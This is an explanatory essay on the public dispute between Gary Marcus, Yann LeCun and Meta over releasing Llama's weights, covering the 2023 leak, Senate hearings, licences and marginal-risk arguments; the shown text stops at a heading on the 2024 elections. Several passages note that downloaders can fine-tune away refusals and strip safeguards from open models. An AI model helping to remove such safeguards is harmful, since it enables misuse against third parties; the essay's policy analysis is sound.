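# Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Meta on the open release of Llama

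## The LLaMA leak and Marcus's first objections, February to June 2023

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting one word after another. Meta, which owns Facebook, released the first in February 2023. OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers, but Meta let outsiders download Llama and run it themselves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, objected that Meta was taking a risk on everyone's behalf with no outside review. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, replied that open models are safer, spread power more widely and speed up innovation. The dispute began with the first Llama model, which Meta had intended only for researchers.

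### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. In training, a computer adjusts billions of them until the model predicts text well, and the resulting values determine what the model does afterwards. The code that runs them is short and often public, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without asking permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose to change its behavior.

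The maker of a closed model keeps that file private. Users type into a website or send requests through an API (a connection between programs), and the maker's servers send text back. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, is offered this way, so OpenAI can filter requests, ban an account or change the model at any time. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the maker then loses most of that control. The maker can still add safeguards, such as training and filters that make the model refuse harmful requests, but a user with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and run it without the filters.

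Strictly, open source software is software that anyone may use, study, change and share. Being able to download a model's weights isn't enough to meet that standard, because the licence may forbid some uses and the maker may keep the training data private. Meta still called Llama open source, and in 2023 most people in the argument, including Marcus, used the term for any model they could download.

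A developer can withdraw a closed model by switching it off. It can't do this with released weights, because every download is a complete copy that works offline and sends nothing back to the developer. The developer can take down its own link, change the licence or take legal action against websites, but none of this deletes the copies people already have, and a single surviving copy is enough to start distribution again. The first LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At the usual two bytes per weight, all four take up about 236 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

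### Marcus and LeCun

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and has founded AI companies. For years he had argued that deep learning (training large layered networks on a lot of data) produces impressive but unreliable systems, and that AI also needs a kind of explicit reasoning these networks lack. LeCun is one of the scientists who made deep learning work, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award for it. The two debated in public in 2017, with the philosopher David Chalmers as moderator. Marcus told TechCrunch in May 2023 that he had wanted another real debate ever since and that LeCun preferred to snipe at him on Twitter.

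By then they had a new disagreement, over whether large language models could do harm. According to Marcus, LeCun saw no possible harm in people using them, though this is Marcus's paraphrase, not LeCun's own wording. Marcus thought current AI was a threat to democracy, but he did not think it could wipe out humanity. He thought less of these systems than LeCun did and feared them more. Those views are consistent, because a propagandist doesn't need a model that gets its facts right, and part of the danger Marcus had in mind was that ordinary users would trust a model that gets them wrong.

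### The release and the leak

Meta offered LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said that few researchers could afford to train or run such models, and that this limited access was holding back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. Meta described itself as "publicly releasing" the model, but this was an overstatement. It granted access case by case to people in academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories, under a licence that barred commercial use. LLaMA was neither closed nor open-weight at this point, because Meta gave the model's weights only to selected outsiders who agreed to its terms.

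The files were worth having. Azhar, Touvron and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. Willison (2023) highlighted the paper's statement that this version can run on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, which a hobbyist could rent or own.

LLaMA leaked after a week. On 3 March, somebody posted a torrent of it on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). A torrent lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The best account of what followed comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who publishes as shawwn (2023). He started the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the pieces that had already arrived.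 They included a working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser publicized the link, which delivered the files from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes a second, fast enough to download the whole set in about 18 minutes.

Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser spent the next 90 minutes copying everything to a hosting service that charges nothing for outgoing data, then changed his download script to use the copy. He assumed that thousands of people used it. He also doubted that the leaker worked at Meta. The company vetted applicants and sent each one a link, and he inferred that one of them had passed it on. The link inside the torrent supports his inference.

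Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. On 20 March, Meta sent a copyright complaint about Presser's project to GitHub, the main website for sharing code (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). GitHub applied it to 403 repositories, the original and other users' copies of it. Even a takedown this broad did not affect the torrent or the files on people's own machines.

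Observers disagreed about how much the leak mattered. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried more about the trend than about LLaMA itself. He wrote that nobody knows everything these models can do, so each wide release is a gamble. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* pointed out that slightly weaker models had been available for years, with almost no documented cases of the widespread malicious use that had long been predicted.

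### Marcus before the Senate

Marcus testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), doesn't support the view, which people sometimes hold, that his campaign against Llama began at this hearing.

His opening statement warned that the new systems would produce "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before", which outsiders would use to affect elections and insiders to manipulate markets. Among companies, he focused on OpenAI. He said it had released plugins for ChatGPT a month after releasing GPT-4, and that these soon led other people to build Auto-GPT, a program that could access the internet and write code. He called AI systems in general "reckless" and compared them to bulls in a china shop. He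 named neither Meta nor LLaMA in the statement. Later, under questioning, he mentioned Meta once, for withdrawing Galactica, an earlier language model, after it ran into problems. He meant this as a point in Meta's favour, or at least against Microsoft, which had kept its Sydney chatbot on the market despite misbehaviour that would have led him to withdraw it.

Asked by Senator John Kennedy for specific rules, Marcus gave three:

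- a safety review before wide deployment, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines
- an agency that would go on monitoring products after release, "with authority to call things back"
- public money for research into more trustworthy AI

He put the threshold for review at roughly 100 million users. A company might deploy something to a million or ten million people, find the problems, and contain them in time.

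All of this suits a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers but works badly for downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them and a model that a few thousand people download may never have 100 million users whom anyone could count. Neither Marcus nor any senator raised this problem, and open source came up only in passing. Marcus said that an open-source model seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide, and speculated that such models might one day target advertising. Altman said twice that new rules should not slow down open-source work, adding the second time that such projects would still have to comply with some rules because a smaller model can also do great harm. Marcus replied that he fully agreed with everything Altman had said, and added that he worried heavy regulation could keep small players out while the big ones carried on.

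He also told Senator Cory Booker that he feared a mix of technocracy and oligarchy, in which a handful of companies shape people's beliefs using data nobody else can see. Meta would later make a very similar argument for open models.

Among these texts, Marcus first addressed LLaMA directly in an interview with TechCrunch that week, and his criticism was mild. He said that open source versus closed "hardly came up" at the hearing and that the right answer wasn't clear. Independent scientists need access, he said, but it may be unwise to give every bad actor arbitrarily powerful tools. He expected the answer to include "a fair degree of open source" along with some limits on what people could do with it and how they could deploy it. He didn't think it was great that LLaMA was out there, and he called Meta's release "a little bit careless". His complaint was mostly about procedure. As far as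 he knew, Meta had consulted nobody, though he allowed that it might have, and no law required it to. He said the same of Microsoft's Bing, a closed product, because it bothered him that either company could make such a decision on its own.

Marcus's fear of misinformation is more directly relevant to open weights than the remedies he proposed. After the hearing he told PBS's *The future of AI* that bad actors would be able to make practically unlimited misinformation at no cost. If that is the threat, a model that runs on one chip, without a company monitoring its use, would suit bad actors better than an account that OpenAI can close.

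### The senators' letter

On 6 June, three weeks after the hearing, the subcommittee's two leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the subject the hearing had not covered. Hawley's office published the full text in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023).

The senators conceded that open models keep a few large firms from dominating the field and let more people find and fix flaws. But they wrote that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, and that it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of that risk. They also said Meta had published far less about safety testing than OpenAI had for GPT-4, and had done little to stop the model from helping with crime. Makers of centralised models can respond to abuse, they argued, while an open model stays available to bad actors permanently. They asked Meta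 to answer nine sets of questions by 15 June, including how many researchers had received the weights, whom Meta had consulted, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own computers.

The charge of foreseeability is the strong one. When a company gives the same file to many strangers, it takes only one of them to end the secrecy. If each of *n* recipients leaks with a small probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 recipients who are each 99.9% reliable, that comes to about 37%. (These numbers are only an illustration. Meta's real figure for recipients was one of the things the senators wanted to know.)

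The footnotes in the copy from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2023) show that the evidence of harm was much thinner. The senators cited no source for their claim that LLaMA will write a note from a fake son begging for money, while ChatGPT refuses. The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold conversations and turn down some requests, while LLaMA was a raw text-completer without such training. Their two examples of LLaMA in use were Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew, and people automating their Tinder chats. The headline they cited about Alpaca gives rising costs as a second reason for the withdrawal, which the senators left out. They also wrote that 96% of deepfakes made with the image generator Stable Diffusion feature women, but the headline they cited for that number is about the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

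Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, though he told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. LeCun put the company's case to the Senate that September. The most useful reply came from Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, who argued from what people now call marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allowed. He said LLaMA was smaller and weaker than the best closed models, and that it was better than the models open-source collectives had released but not dramatically bigger. He therefore did not consider the release an unacceptable risk, and he thought it was often better to regulate uses of a technology than its availability. He added that withholding LLaMA would have changed little, because a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since released Falcon, an even better open model.

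The point about Falcon is weaker than it looks because Falcon appeared later. It doesn't show what spammers could do in March, when LLaMA was the most capable model anyone could download. But it suggests that if Meta had held LLaMA back, spammers would have waited months rather than years for a comparable model.

### Would Marcus's rules have stopped the leak?

On 13 June Marcus answered the senators' follow-up questions in writing, this time covering small releases as well as large ones. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) proposed minimal requirements, such as "simple registration", for small research deployments. A company planning a large deployment would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough, and outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards. He also wanted watermarks to trace harmful output to its source, and a framework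 to make companies responsible for harms they cause indirectly.

If these rules had been in force on 24 February, Meta would have registered LLaMA before sending out the links. Its offer to vetted researchers under a noncommercial licence seems to fit the description of a small research deployment. Nothing in the light tier would have prevented a recipient from copying the files, so someone could still have posted them on 4chan a week later, as happened. Registration might have helped investigators find the leaker, but Meta could probably do that already, if Presser was right that each applicant got a personal link.

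After the leak, LLaMA was in wide circulation, so the heavier tier ought to apply. But the person who posted the files on 4chan would not submit a safety case, and Meta had already tried to withdraw the model, which is what an agency would order it to do. Watermarks would not have helped much either. Text watermarks usually work by slightly changing how the code that runs the model chooses each next word, and Presser rewrote that part of LLaMA's code within days, just to get better output. Liability is the most likely of Marcus's proposals to have made a difference, since a company that expects to pay for what strangers do with its model has a reason to be careful about who gets it. He didn't say whether it would cover a model that somebody else had leaked.

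The rules do work if a regulator sorts releases by how far the model could spread, not by how many people the company means to serve. Any transfer of weights to a large group of outsiders would then need a safety case in advance. An examiner would have asked what happens when one recipient shares the file, and Meta had no good answer. Meta would probably have ended up using one of the alternatives in the senators' letter. An API would have prevented this leak because Meta would have kept the weights, but researchers could only have queried the model. They couldn't have examined its internals or retrained it freely, which was the sort of work Meta said it wanted to encourage. A restricted environment on Meta's own machines could have allowed more, but Meta would have had to pay for the computing, and researchers looking for faults in its model would have been working under its supervision.

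## Llama 2 and the two arguments, July to December 2023

Meta adopted neither of the alternatives in the senators' letter. On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, it released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use. Anyone who gave Meta contact details and accepted the licence could download the weights, so Llama 2 was an open-weight model from the start, whereas the original LLaMA had become one only through a leak.

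Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, reported Meta's reasons for the release. Zuckerberg expected a more open ecosystem to "unlock more progress", and Meta said outside developers would stress test the models and help to fix them. Taylor (2023) reported for Fortune that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, defended the release to the BBC the next day. Clegg called the models "quite stupid" in many ways and far short of the superintelligent machines people feared, and said that Meta's were safer than any other open ones.

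### The licence and the decision behind it

Two clauses of the licence protected Meta from competitors. One barred users from improving any other large language model with Llama 2 or its output. The other required a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, which Meta could grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". This limit applied only to user numbers in June 2023, the month before release, so in effect the clause covered a few companies that were already very large. A start-up that passed 700 million users later would not need permission. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Meta seemed to want a little control over who used the model and for what. He still thought the release was far more open than others, though not fully open source.

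The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected to Meta's use of the term. IBM's *What is Llama 2?* quotes the initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, who welcomed the wider access but said that Meta had "created the misunderstanding" that Llama 2 was open source. The definition rules out discrimination against any person or group, which the 700-million clause plainly involves. It also rules out limits on fields of use, such as Meta's ban on using the model for violence or crime.

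That ban did little for safety. David Evan Harris, who had managed responsible-AI research at Meta, told Nover in *Why Meta opened up* that "the threat of lawsuit is the enforcement". Google has to take that threat seriously and an anonymous fraudster doesn't, so the licence constrained Meta's rivals much more than it constrained the people its critics worried about.

According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun said in an interview at the VivaTech conference in June 2026 that Meta's leaders had argued every week about whether to open Llama 2. He and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, pressed hard for release, until Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." LeCun had already written in an autumn 2023 post on X, preserved in a collection on Hugging Face, that the "groundswell of interest" in the first Llama and in Meta's earlier open software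 had convinced the leadership that the benefits would overwhelmingly outweigh the risks. Some of that interest presumably came from people with leaked copies, so the leak probably helped make the case for opening the next model. However, demand for a model is much better evidence of its benefits than of its risks.

### Marcus on who should decide

Marcus answered with a short post in early November. His newsletter's archive, *Sitemap* (2023), places it between his reaction to the White House executive order on AI of 30 October and his first post on Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI on 17 November. Marcus, in *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk*, named neither Meta nor Llama, though no other company fits his description. He made four claims:

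- Nobody knows for sure that open-source AI has no serious consequences, for example through bioweapons or misinformation.
- A giant company that is behind in AI, at least in public profile, is pushing open source aggressively, apparently to raise that profile.
- It has moved as quickly as possible, apparently without any outside oversight and without waiting for formal results or scientific consensus.
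- There is a "nonzero chance" that it has put everyone at massive risk.

He concluded that people should be more patient about comparing risks and benefits, and called it "terrifying" that a single company could make this decision for all of humanity. His argument concerns who may take a risk when nobody knows how likely it is to end badly. He didn't call for a ban or predict a disaster.

The claim about motive has some support. Nover writes that Meta reportedly felt left behind by ChatGPT in early 2023. LeCun proposed releasing the first LLaMA openly, the legal team warned that this could attract regulators, and Zuckerberg sided with LeCun, partly to win talent and attention. A bad motive is a reason to distrust the company's own estimate of a model's danger, though it doesn't make the model dangerous.

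"As quickly as possible" looks overstated, given that Meta's leaders debated the release week after week. The claim about oversight is harder to judge. Meta said third parties had attacked the model before release to find faults, which is known as red-teaming. LeCun told senators in September that a Meta team separate from the model's builders had spent thousands of hours on the same work. He also cited testing by hackers at the DEF CON conference, but that took place in August, after the weights were public. None of these testers could have stopped the release, so Marcus was right that outsiders had no say in it, though he was wrong if he meant that none had tested Llama 2.

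The weak point of the argument is its "nonzero chance" standard, which would require outside approval for practically every release. Releasing a closed model also carries some chance of serious harm, and in May Marcus himself had criticised Microsoft's closed Bing chatbot on similar grounds.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is seriously harmful, *L* the damage if its maker releases it anyway, and *c* the loss from delaying it for a review that would reliably catch the problem. The review is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose *c* is 1 unit. If a harmful open model would do 100 units of damage because nobody can withdraw it, the review is worthwhile if *p* is above 1%. If the model were closed and its maker could stop the damage at 10 units, *p* would have to be above 10%. At a probability of 5%, it therefore makes sense to review the open model before release and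 launch the closed one without a review. At 0.1%, it makes sense to launch both without a review.

(The numbers are invented, and only the comparison matters.)

Since nobody can recall weights, Marcus does have a reason to treat open releases differently, but only if the risk is more than trivial and a review could detect it. He didn't estimate the risk or say what the "formal results" would look like, and in 2023 there was no generally accepted test for whether a language model was safe to release. A review that can't tell harmful models from harmless ones has no benefit to offset *c*.

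His conclusion about unilateral decisions is better supported than his claim about the odds. Meta would get much of the benefit of a release, through reputation and free engineering work, while strangers would suffer most of the damage from misuse. Even an honest company in that position has too little reason to delay. There is also a selection problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If several companies hold similar models and any of them can release one, the decision falls to the company most optimistic about the risk, which is also more likely than the others to have underestimated it.

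But withholding a model also carries a nonzero chance of massive harm to other people. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, argues that restrictions would leave the most powerful AI to groups rich enough to train it or ruthless enough to steal it, and that such groups could become more powerful than any state. Marcus can accept this and still hold that some public body should weigh the two dangers, since he asked only that one company not decide alone. He returned to the point a few weeks later in *Critical national security questions should not be decided unilaterally*, where he called the question of open-sourcing increasingly powerful AI "one of the thorniest" around and used it as an example of technology companies taking over decisions that belong to states.

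### LeCun's case to the Senate

LeCun had argued the other side before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI and offered open sharing as one way to start addressing both.

On safety, he argued that when many researchers and developers can test a model, they find vulnerabilities that the community can then fix in the open. Some of the best evidence for this came from safety researchers who worried about AI more than he did, including Max Tegmark, who was arguing with LeCun about extinction risk at the time. They studied the inner workings of open models, including Llama 2, which generally requires access to the weights. In another post in a Hugging Face collection, LeCun replied to a user who had called this research "excellent". He said that he did acknowledge risks, and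 that open research was the best way to understand and reduce them.

On access, LeCun argued that most businesses and universities cannot afford to train a large model, so a free one lets them do work they otherwise couldn't. He also expected a shared model to become an industry standard. Dozens of companies would build on it instead of each training their own, and the products they sold might be closed. He had been confident of this since at least May, when he told the New York Times, in a line VentureBeat repeated, that "the platform that will win will be the open one".

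Finally, LeCun said that if American companies shared their tools, the United States would improve its models faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them. His prediction depended on Americans working faster, because a rival can download the same file on the same day. LeCun drew support from another witness, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argued that countries gain most from a technology by spreading it through their whole economy, and that China was bad at this. Ding counted 159 American universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, against 29 in China.

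But Ding did not think this settled the case for open weights. When the chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Mark Warner, asked him about Chinese military and intelligence use of released models, Ding agreed that openness suits basic architecture such as internet protocols. He was less convinced that it suits specific, powerful models, and he preferred OpenAI's practice of offering access only through an API (committee transcript, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

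LeCun's position was less absolute than his posts on X suggest. He wrote that sharing "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what he was proposing, LeCun said that openness should certainly not be mandatory and that governments should not regulate it "out of existence".

LeCun didn't say which models should stay closed, or who would decide. Warner pressed him on whether vendors alone should weigh risk against benefit. LeCun answered that this is why regulations exist, and gave driver-assistance systems and medical image analysis as examples of products that regulators check before sale. Warner still took him to be leaving the decision to companies, which seems right for base models. LeCun wanted to regulate products but not research and development, and he treated a model like Llama 2 as infrastructure for products. Regulators would check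 a diagnostic tool built on Llama 2 before a hospital could buy it, but product regulation wouldn't cover somebody who runs the weights at home to write fraudulent emails, because that person never puts a product on the market.

The other witnesses' views were closer to Marcus's here. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought Congress would probably need something like the FDA for AI, and Ding suggested that companies let outside researchers study a model at several stages of its training.

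When asked how Meta judges whether a release is safe, LeCun said that the company had vetted the people who could download the first LLaMA, and that open language models had been around for three years without the predicted harm. He did not mention the leak, which had made the vetting irrelevant within a week.

But LeCun did fear proprietary AI assistants. He told Ossoff that within a decade or two they would mediate nearly all the information people receive, and that such a system "cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous". Marcus had described a very similar oligarchy to Senator Booker in May, but he wanted a public authority to restrain the companies, whereas LeCun wanted to give everyone the model.

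### Does the comparison with Linux hold?

LeCun's favourite precedent was the software that runs the internet, including the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. He told the committee that this infrastructure had started out commercial and that open platforms won because they were safer and easier to customise. The internet itself grew out of government and university networks, so he seems to have had web servers in mind. In an autumn post in the first Hugging Face collection, he recalled Microsoft and Sun Microsystems fighting over that market in the mid-1990s. Linux and Apache later took much of it.

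Linux becomes more secure when somebody finds a flaw, a maintainer writes a patch and the people who run Linux install it. Its developers can't recall old copies any more than Meta can, so the lack of a recall doesn't by itself invalidate the comparison. Patching works because the person running a server is usually one of the people an attack would hurt, and so wants the patch. Likewise, if researchers discover that a company's customer-service bot built on Llama 2 can be tricked into revealing private data, the company has a strong reason to switch to a corrected version.

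A fraudster has the opposite incentive. The public would call it a flaw that the model will write a convincing scam, but the fraudster uses the model for that reason. They will keep the old copy or fine-tune the new one until it writes scams too. LeCun's analogy therefore works for faults that hurt the user but fails when the user is harming other people, as in both of Marcus's examples, bioweapons and misinformation.

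This problem had already occurred with image generators. Princeton Engineering (2024) compares two cases of fake nude images. When people used a closed Microsoft tool to make such pictures of Taylor Swift, Microsoft quickly fixed it. People also used offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open model, to make sexual images of real women and others without their consent, and this could not be fixed because users could remove the guardrails themselves. The article treats image and voice generators as a worse case than language models, so the comparison shows how safeguards on an open model can fail, but not that Llama 2 did comparable damage. Safeguards on closed models can fail too, though OpenAI could repair ChatGPT's for all users at once. Warner complained at the hearing that people had got past ChatGPT's safeguards with very little effort, and he counted this in favour of open testing.

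LeCun's second answer didn't depend on patches. He told Warner that well-meaning people with AI far outnumber malicious ones and have more resources. Meta, for instance, already used AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda and other banned material. This is a reasonable reply about misinformation on social networks, where a filter can catch a post whatever model wrote it. It is less helpful against attacks that reach the victim without passing through a platform.

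Llama 2 also differed from Linux in who built it. Programmers outside any one company write improvements that become part of the next version of Linux. Llama 2's weights came from a training run that, as LeCun said, "only large companies can do at the moment". Outsiders could fine-tune their copies, but they depended on Meta for the next base model, and the licence barred them from using Llama 2's output to improve a rival model. LeCun acknowledged a gap in autumn 2023, when he wrote that human feedback for open models needed to come from the public, in the style of Wikipedia, and asked who wanted to build the platform for it.

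### Arrogance, capture and the exchanges on X

In October, before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, LeCun made his case more sharply to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he blamed calls for regulation on the "superiority complex" of leading companies that claimed only they could develop AI safely. He called this "incredibly arrogant" and warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest firms shape the rules to keep others out. In an X post copied into the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he said the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were doing the lobbying, and that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI".

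The charge of arrogance doesn't fit Marcus very well, because he ran none of these companies and argued that no company, including OpenAI, should make the decision alone. The worry about regulatory capture does apply to his proposals, because rules can favour incumbents whatever their advocates intend. Google could easily afford a safety case that costs a million dollars, but the expense could put a start-up out of business. Marcus had acknowledged in May that heavy regulation might favour incumbents. Still, Meta was an incumbent itself, and a rule that covered only large releases of weights would have affected Meta first, although it would also have burdened smaller developers of open models such as the French company Mistral.

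Very little of what the two men said to each other about Llama on X survives in accessible sources. The collections of LeCun's posts, many of them cut short, contain no exchange with Marcus on the subject. According to Benzinga, the quarrel that made news was between LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner, over human extinction. LeCun's relations with Marcus were clearly poor by December, when Marcus published a post titled "Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act", apparently referring to LeCun.

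LeCun addressed both of Marcus's examples without replying to Marcus directly. On 30 July, LeCun (2023) shared an article in which the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that bad actors have no trouble generating misinformation, but that distributing it and persuading people is hard. In the autumn, LeCun wrote that a language model might save someone trying to make a bioweapon a little time compared with a search engine, but asked whether they would then know how to do "the hard lab work".

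Both replies are arguments about marginal risk, and for Llama 2 they are fairly convincing. They lower *p* in the arithmetic above, perhaps far enough that a review would not be worth the delay. They are much weaker as a defence of releasing later models. A commenter on Marcus's post quoted the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who was worried about the weights of future models. Esvelt thought sharing these would give everyone an "amoral biotech-expert tutor", and a good enough tutor could also help with the lab work.

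## Llama 3, Zuckerberg's letter and the record of misuse

In July 2023 Nick Clegg defended Llama 2 by calling it "quite stupid", but that defence was harder to make for the next generation. On 18 April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, calling it "the most capable openly available LLM to date" (Meta, 2024). On 23 July it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. By then, according to Fortune (2024), Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals in speed and accuracy. LeCun put it on a par with the best of them. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed Meta's test results and early users' reactions and placed the largest version somewhat behind OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released less than three months earlier.

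### Zuckerberg's letter

Zuckerberg published a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", with the July release. In it he used LeCun's comparison with Linux and predicted that Llama would become the industry standard as Linux had.

Zuckerberg began his business case by arguing that developers who download Llama can fine-tune their own versions and keep their data on their own machines, without a supplier being able to change the model or its terms of service. He also said that running the largest model would cost about half as much as using GPT-4o. Alyssa Vance, whom thezvi quotes, replied that this holds only for a firm with millions of dollars' worth of hardware, engineers to maintain it and dozens of simultaneous users around the clock.

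Zuckerberg suggested, as TIME reported, that companies with closed models might be warning about open ones because they make their money from selling access. Meta doesn't sell access to its models, so giving them away costs it little revenue, but it had a commercial interest too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024) points out that, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Meta has no cloud business through which to offer AI cheaply, so it gains from a model that every cloud company can host. Zuckerberg also complained at length about Apple, which takes a cut of sales in iPhone apps and had blocked features Meta wanted to launch. He didn't want to depend on another company's platform again.

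On safety, Zuckerberg separated unintentional harm from intentional harm. Unintentional harm ranged from the influence of chatbots on billions of users to what he called "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios". To prevent it he relied, as LeCun had, on the larger number of people who can inspect an open model. Zuckerberg did mention catastrophic risk, contrary to thezvi's complaint, but he offered the same remedy for it as for the milder harms. Inspection works when a fault shows up gradually and somebody has time to fix it. It would help much less if people lost control of a model soon after it gained a new ability. Inspectors also had only part of what they needed, because Meta kept the training data private.

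### Can large actors check small ones?

Marcus's worries concern intentional harm. Zuckerberg answered that when AI is widely available, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". If everyone has models of roughly the same generation, the side with more computing power can run more copies, and governments and big companies have far more computing power than a gang of fraudsters. His example, which LeCun had also used, was Meta's policing of its own social networks.

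thezvi objected that Meta can police its networks because its tools are better than the attackers' tools, and saw no reason to give up that advantage. Zuckerberg could answer that computing power would still favour the defender. Whether this is enough depends on the attack. Suppose a platform filters a million AI-written scam posts and catches 99.9% of them. The thousand it misses will hurt some people, but the platform can live with that. If a government stopped 99.9% of a thousand attempts to release a dangerous pathogen, the one it missed could be a catastrophe, and more computing power wouldn't get a treatment to patients quickly. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI made this point to TIME, saying that a virus can kill in days while deploying a treatment can take years.

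The argument also depends on the defender being rich and well-meaning. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, also said that cyberattacks and disinformation are much more dangerous to countries with new institutions and few resources. In those countries, fraudsters might get Llama long before the police had enough computers to stop them.

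Zuckerberg argued that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it. He concluded that closing models would leave the best ones to a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without. Miotti said that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was "to just give it to them for free". Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and security, replied more carefully in comments quoted by thezvi. He supported the release of the 405-billion-weight model, but pointed out that a thief keeps a stolen model secret, while a public release delivers it to everyone, including criminals who could never have stolen it. He also thought companies could protect weights, because the files are so large that theft is easier to notice. At two bytes per weight, the largest Llama takes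 up about 810 gigabytes.

Jonathan Taplin, a writer on technology and society, came closest to Marcus's argument of the previous November. In *Move fast and break things?*, in The Hill, Taplin said that Meta would benefit from open release while everyone else suffered the harm from misuse, and that Meta was giving up even the ability to see what people did with its models.

thezvi expected very little harm from Llama 3.1 itself and objected mainly to the precedent, since Zuckerberg seemed to intend to keep releasing stronger models until somebody stopped him. He also found a flaw in Meta's safety evidence. Meta's testers had found that the model gave "insignificant uplift" to people planning cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Users can remove the safeguards from downloadable weights, so a test like this is informative only if the testers had a version without them. He thought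 the model was safe because comparable closed models had caused no disaster, and he doubted that Meta's tests would have caught a dangerous one.

### Marginal risk and the bottleneck argument

That is an argument about marginal risk, like Christopher Manning's defence of the first LLaMA. Marginal risk is the expected harm if the developer releases the model minus the expected harm if it doesn't. The expected harm without a release is usually well above zero, because a propagandist without Llama can still use ChatGPT, other open models, Photoshop and hired writers.

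Arvind Narayanan, whom LeCun cited on misinformation, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor had applied this thinking to the LLaMA leak. In March 2023 they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the cost of producing lies is not what limits influence operations, a point they credited to the philosopher Seth Lazar. A later essay of theirs named the real bottleneck as distribution. In rough terms, the number of people a campaign misleads is

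*min*(*W*, *D*) × *r*

where *W* is the number of readings its writers could supply material for, *D* is the number of readings it can actually obtain, and *r* is the share of readings that change somebody's mind. If *D* is already smaller than *W*, a machine that writes faster changes nothing. Marcus's warning about lies at unprecedented scale needs *W* to be the limit, or else needs AI to raise *r*.

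Narayanan and Kapoor expected Marcus to have "important counterarguments." They wrote that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use over the next few months.

Some evidence suggested that writing did matter. Before the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per person per week, and a language model can write that many in a minute. But the staff also ran fake personas across 470 pages, accounts and groups, so much of their work went into distribution.

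### The 2024 elections

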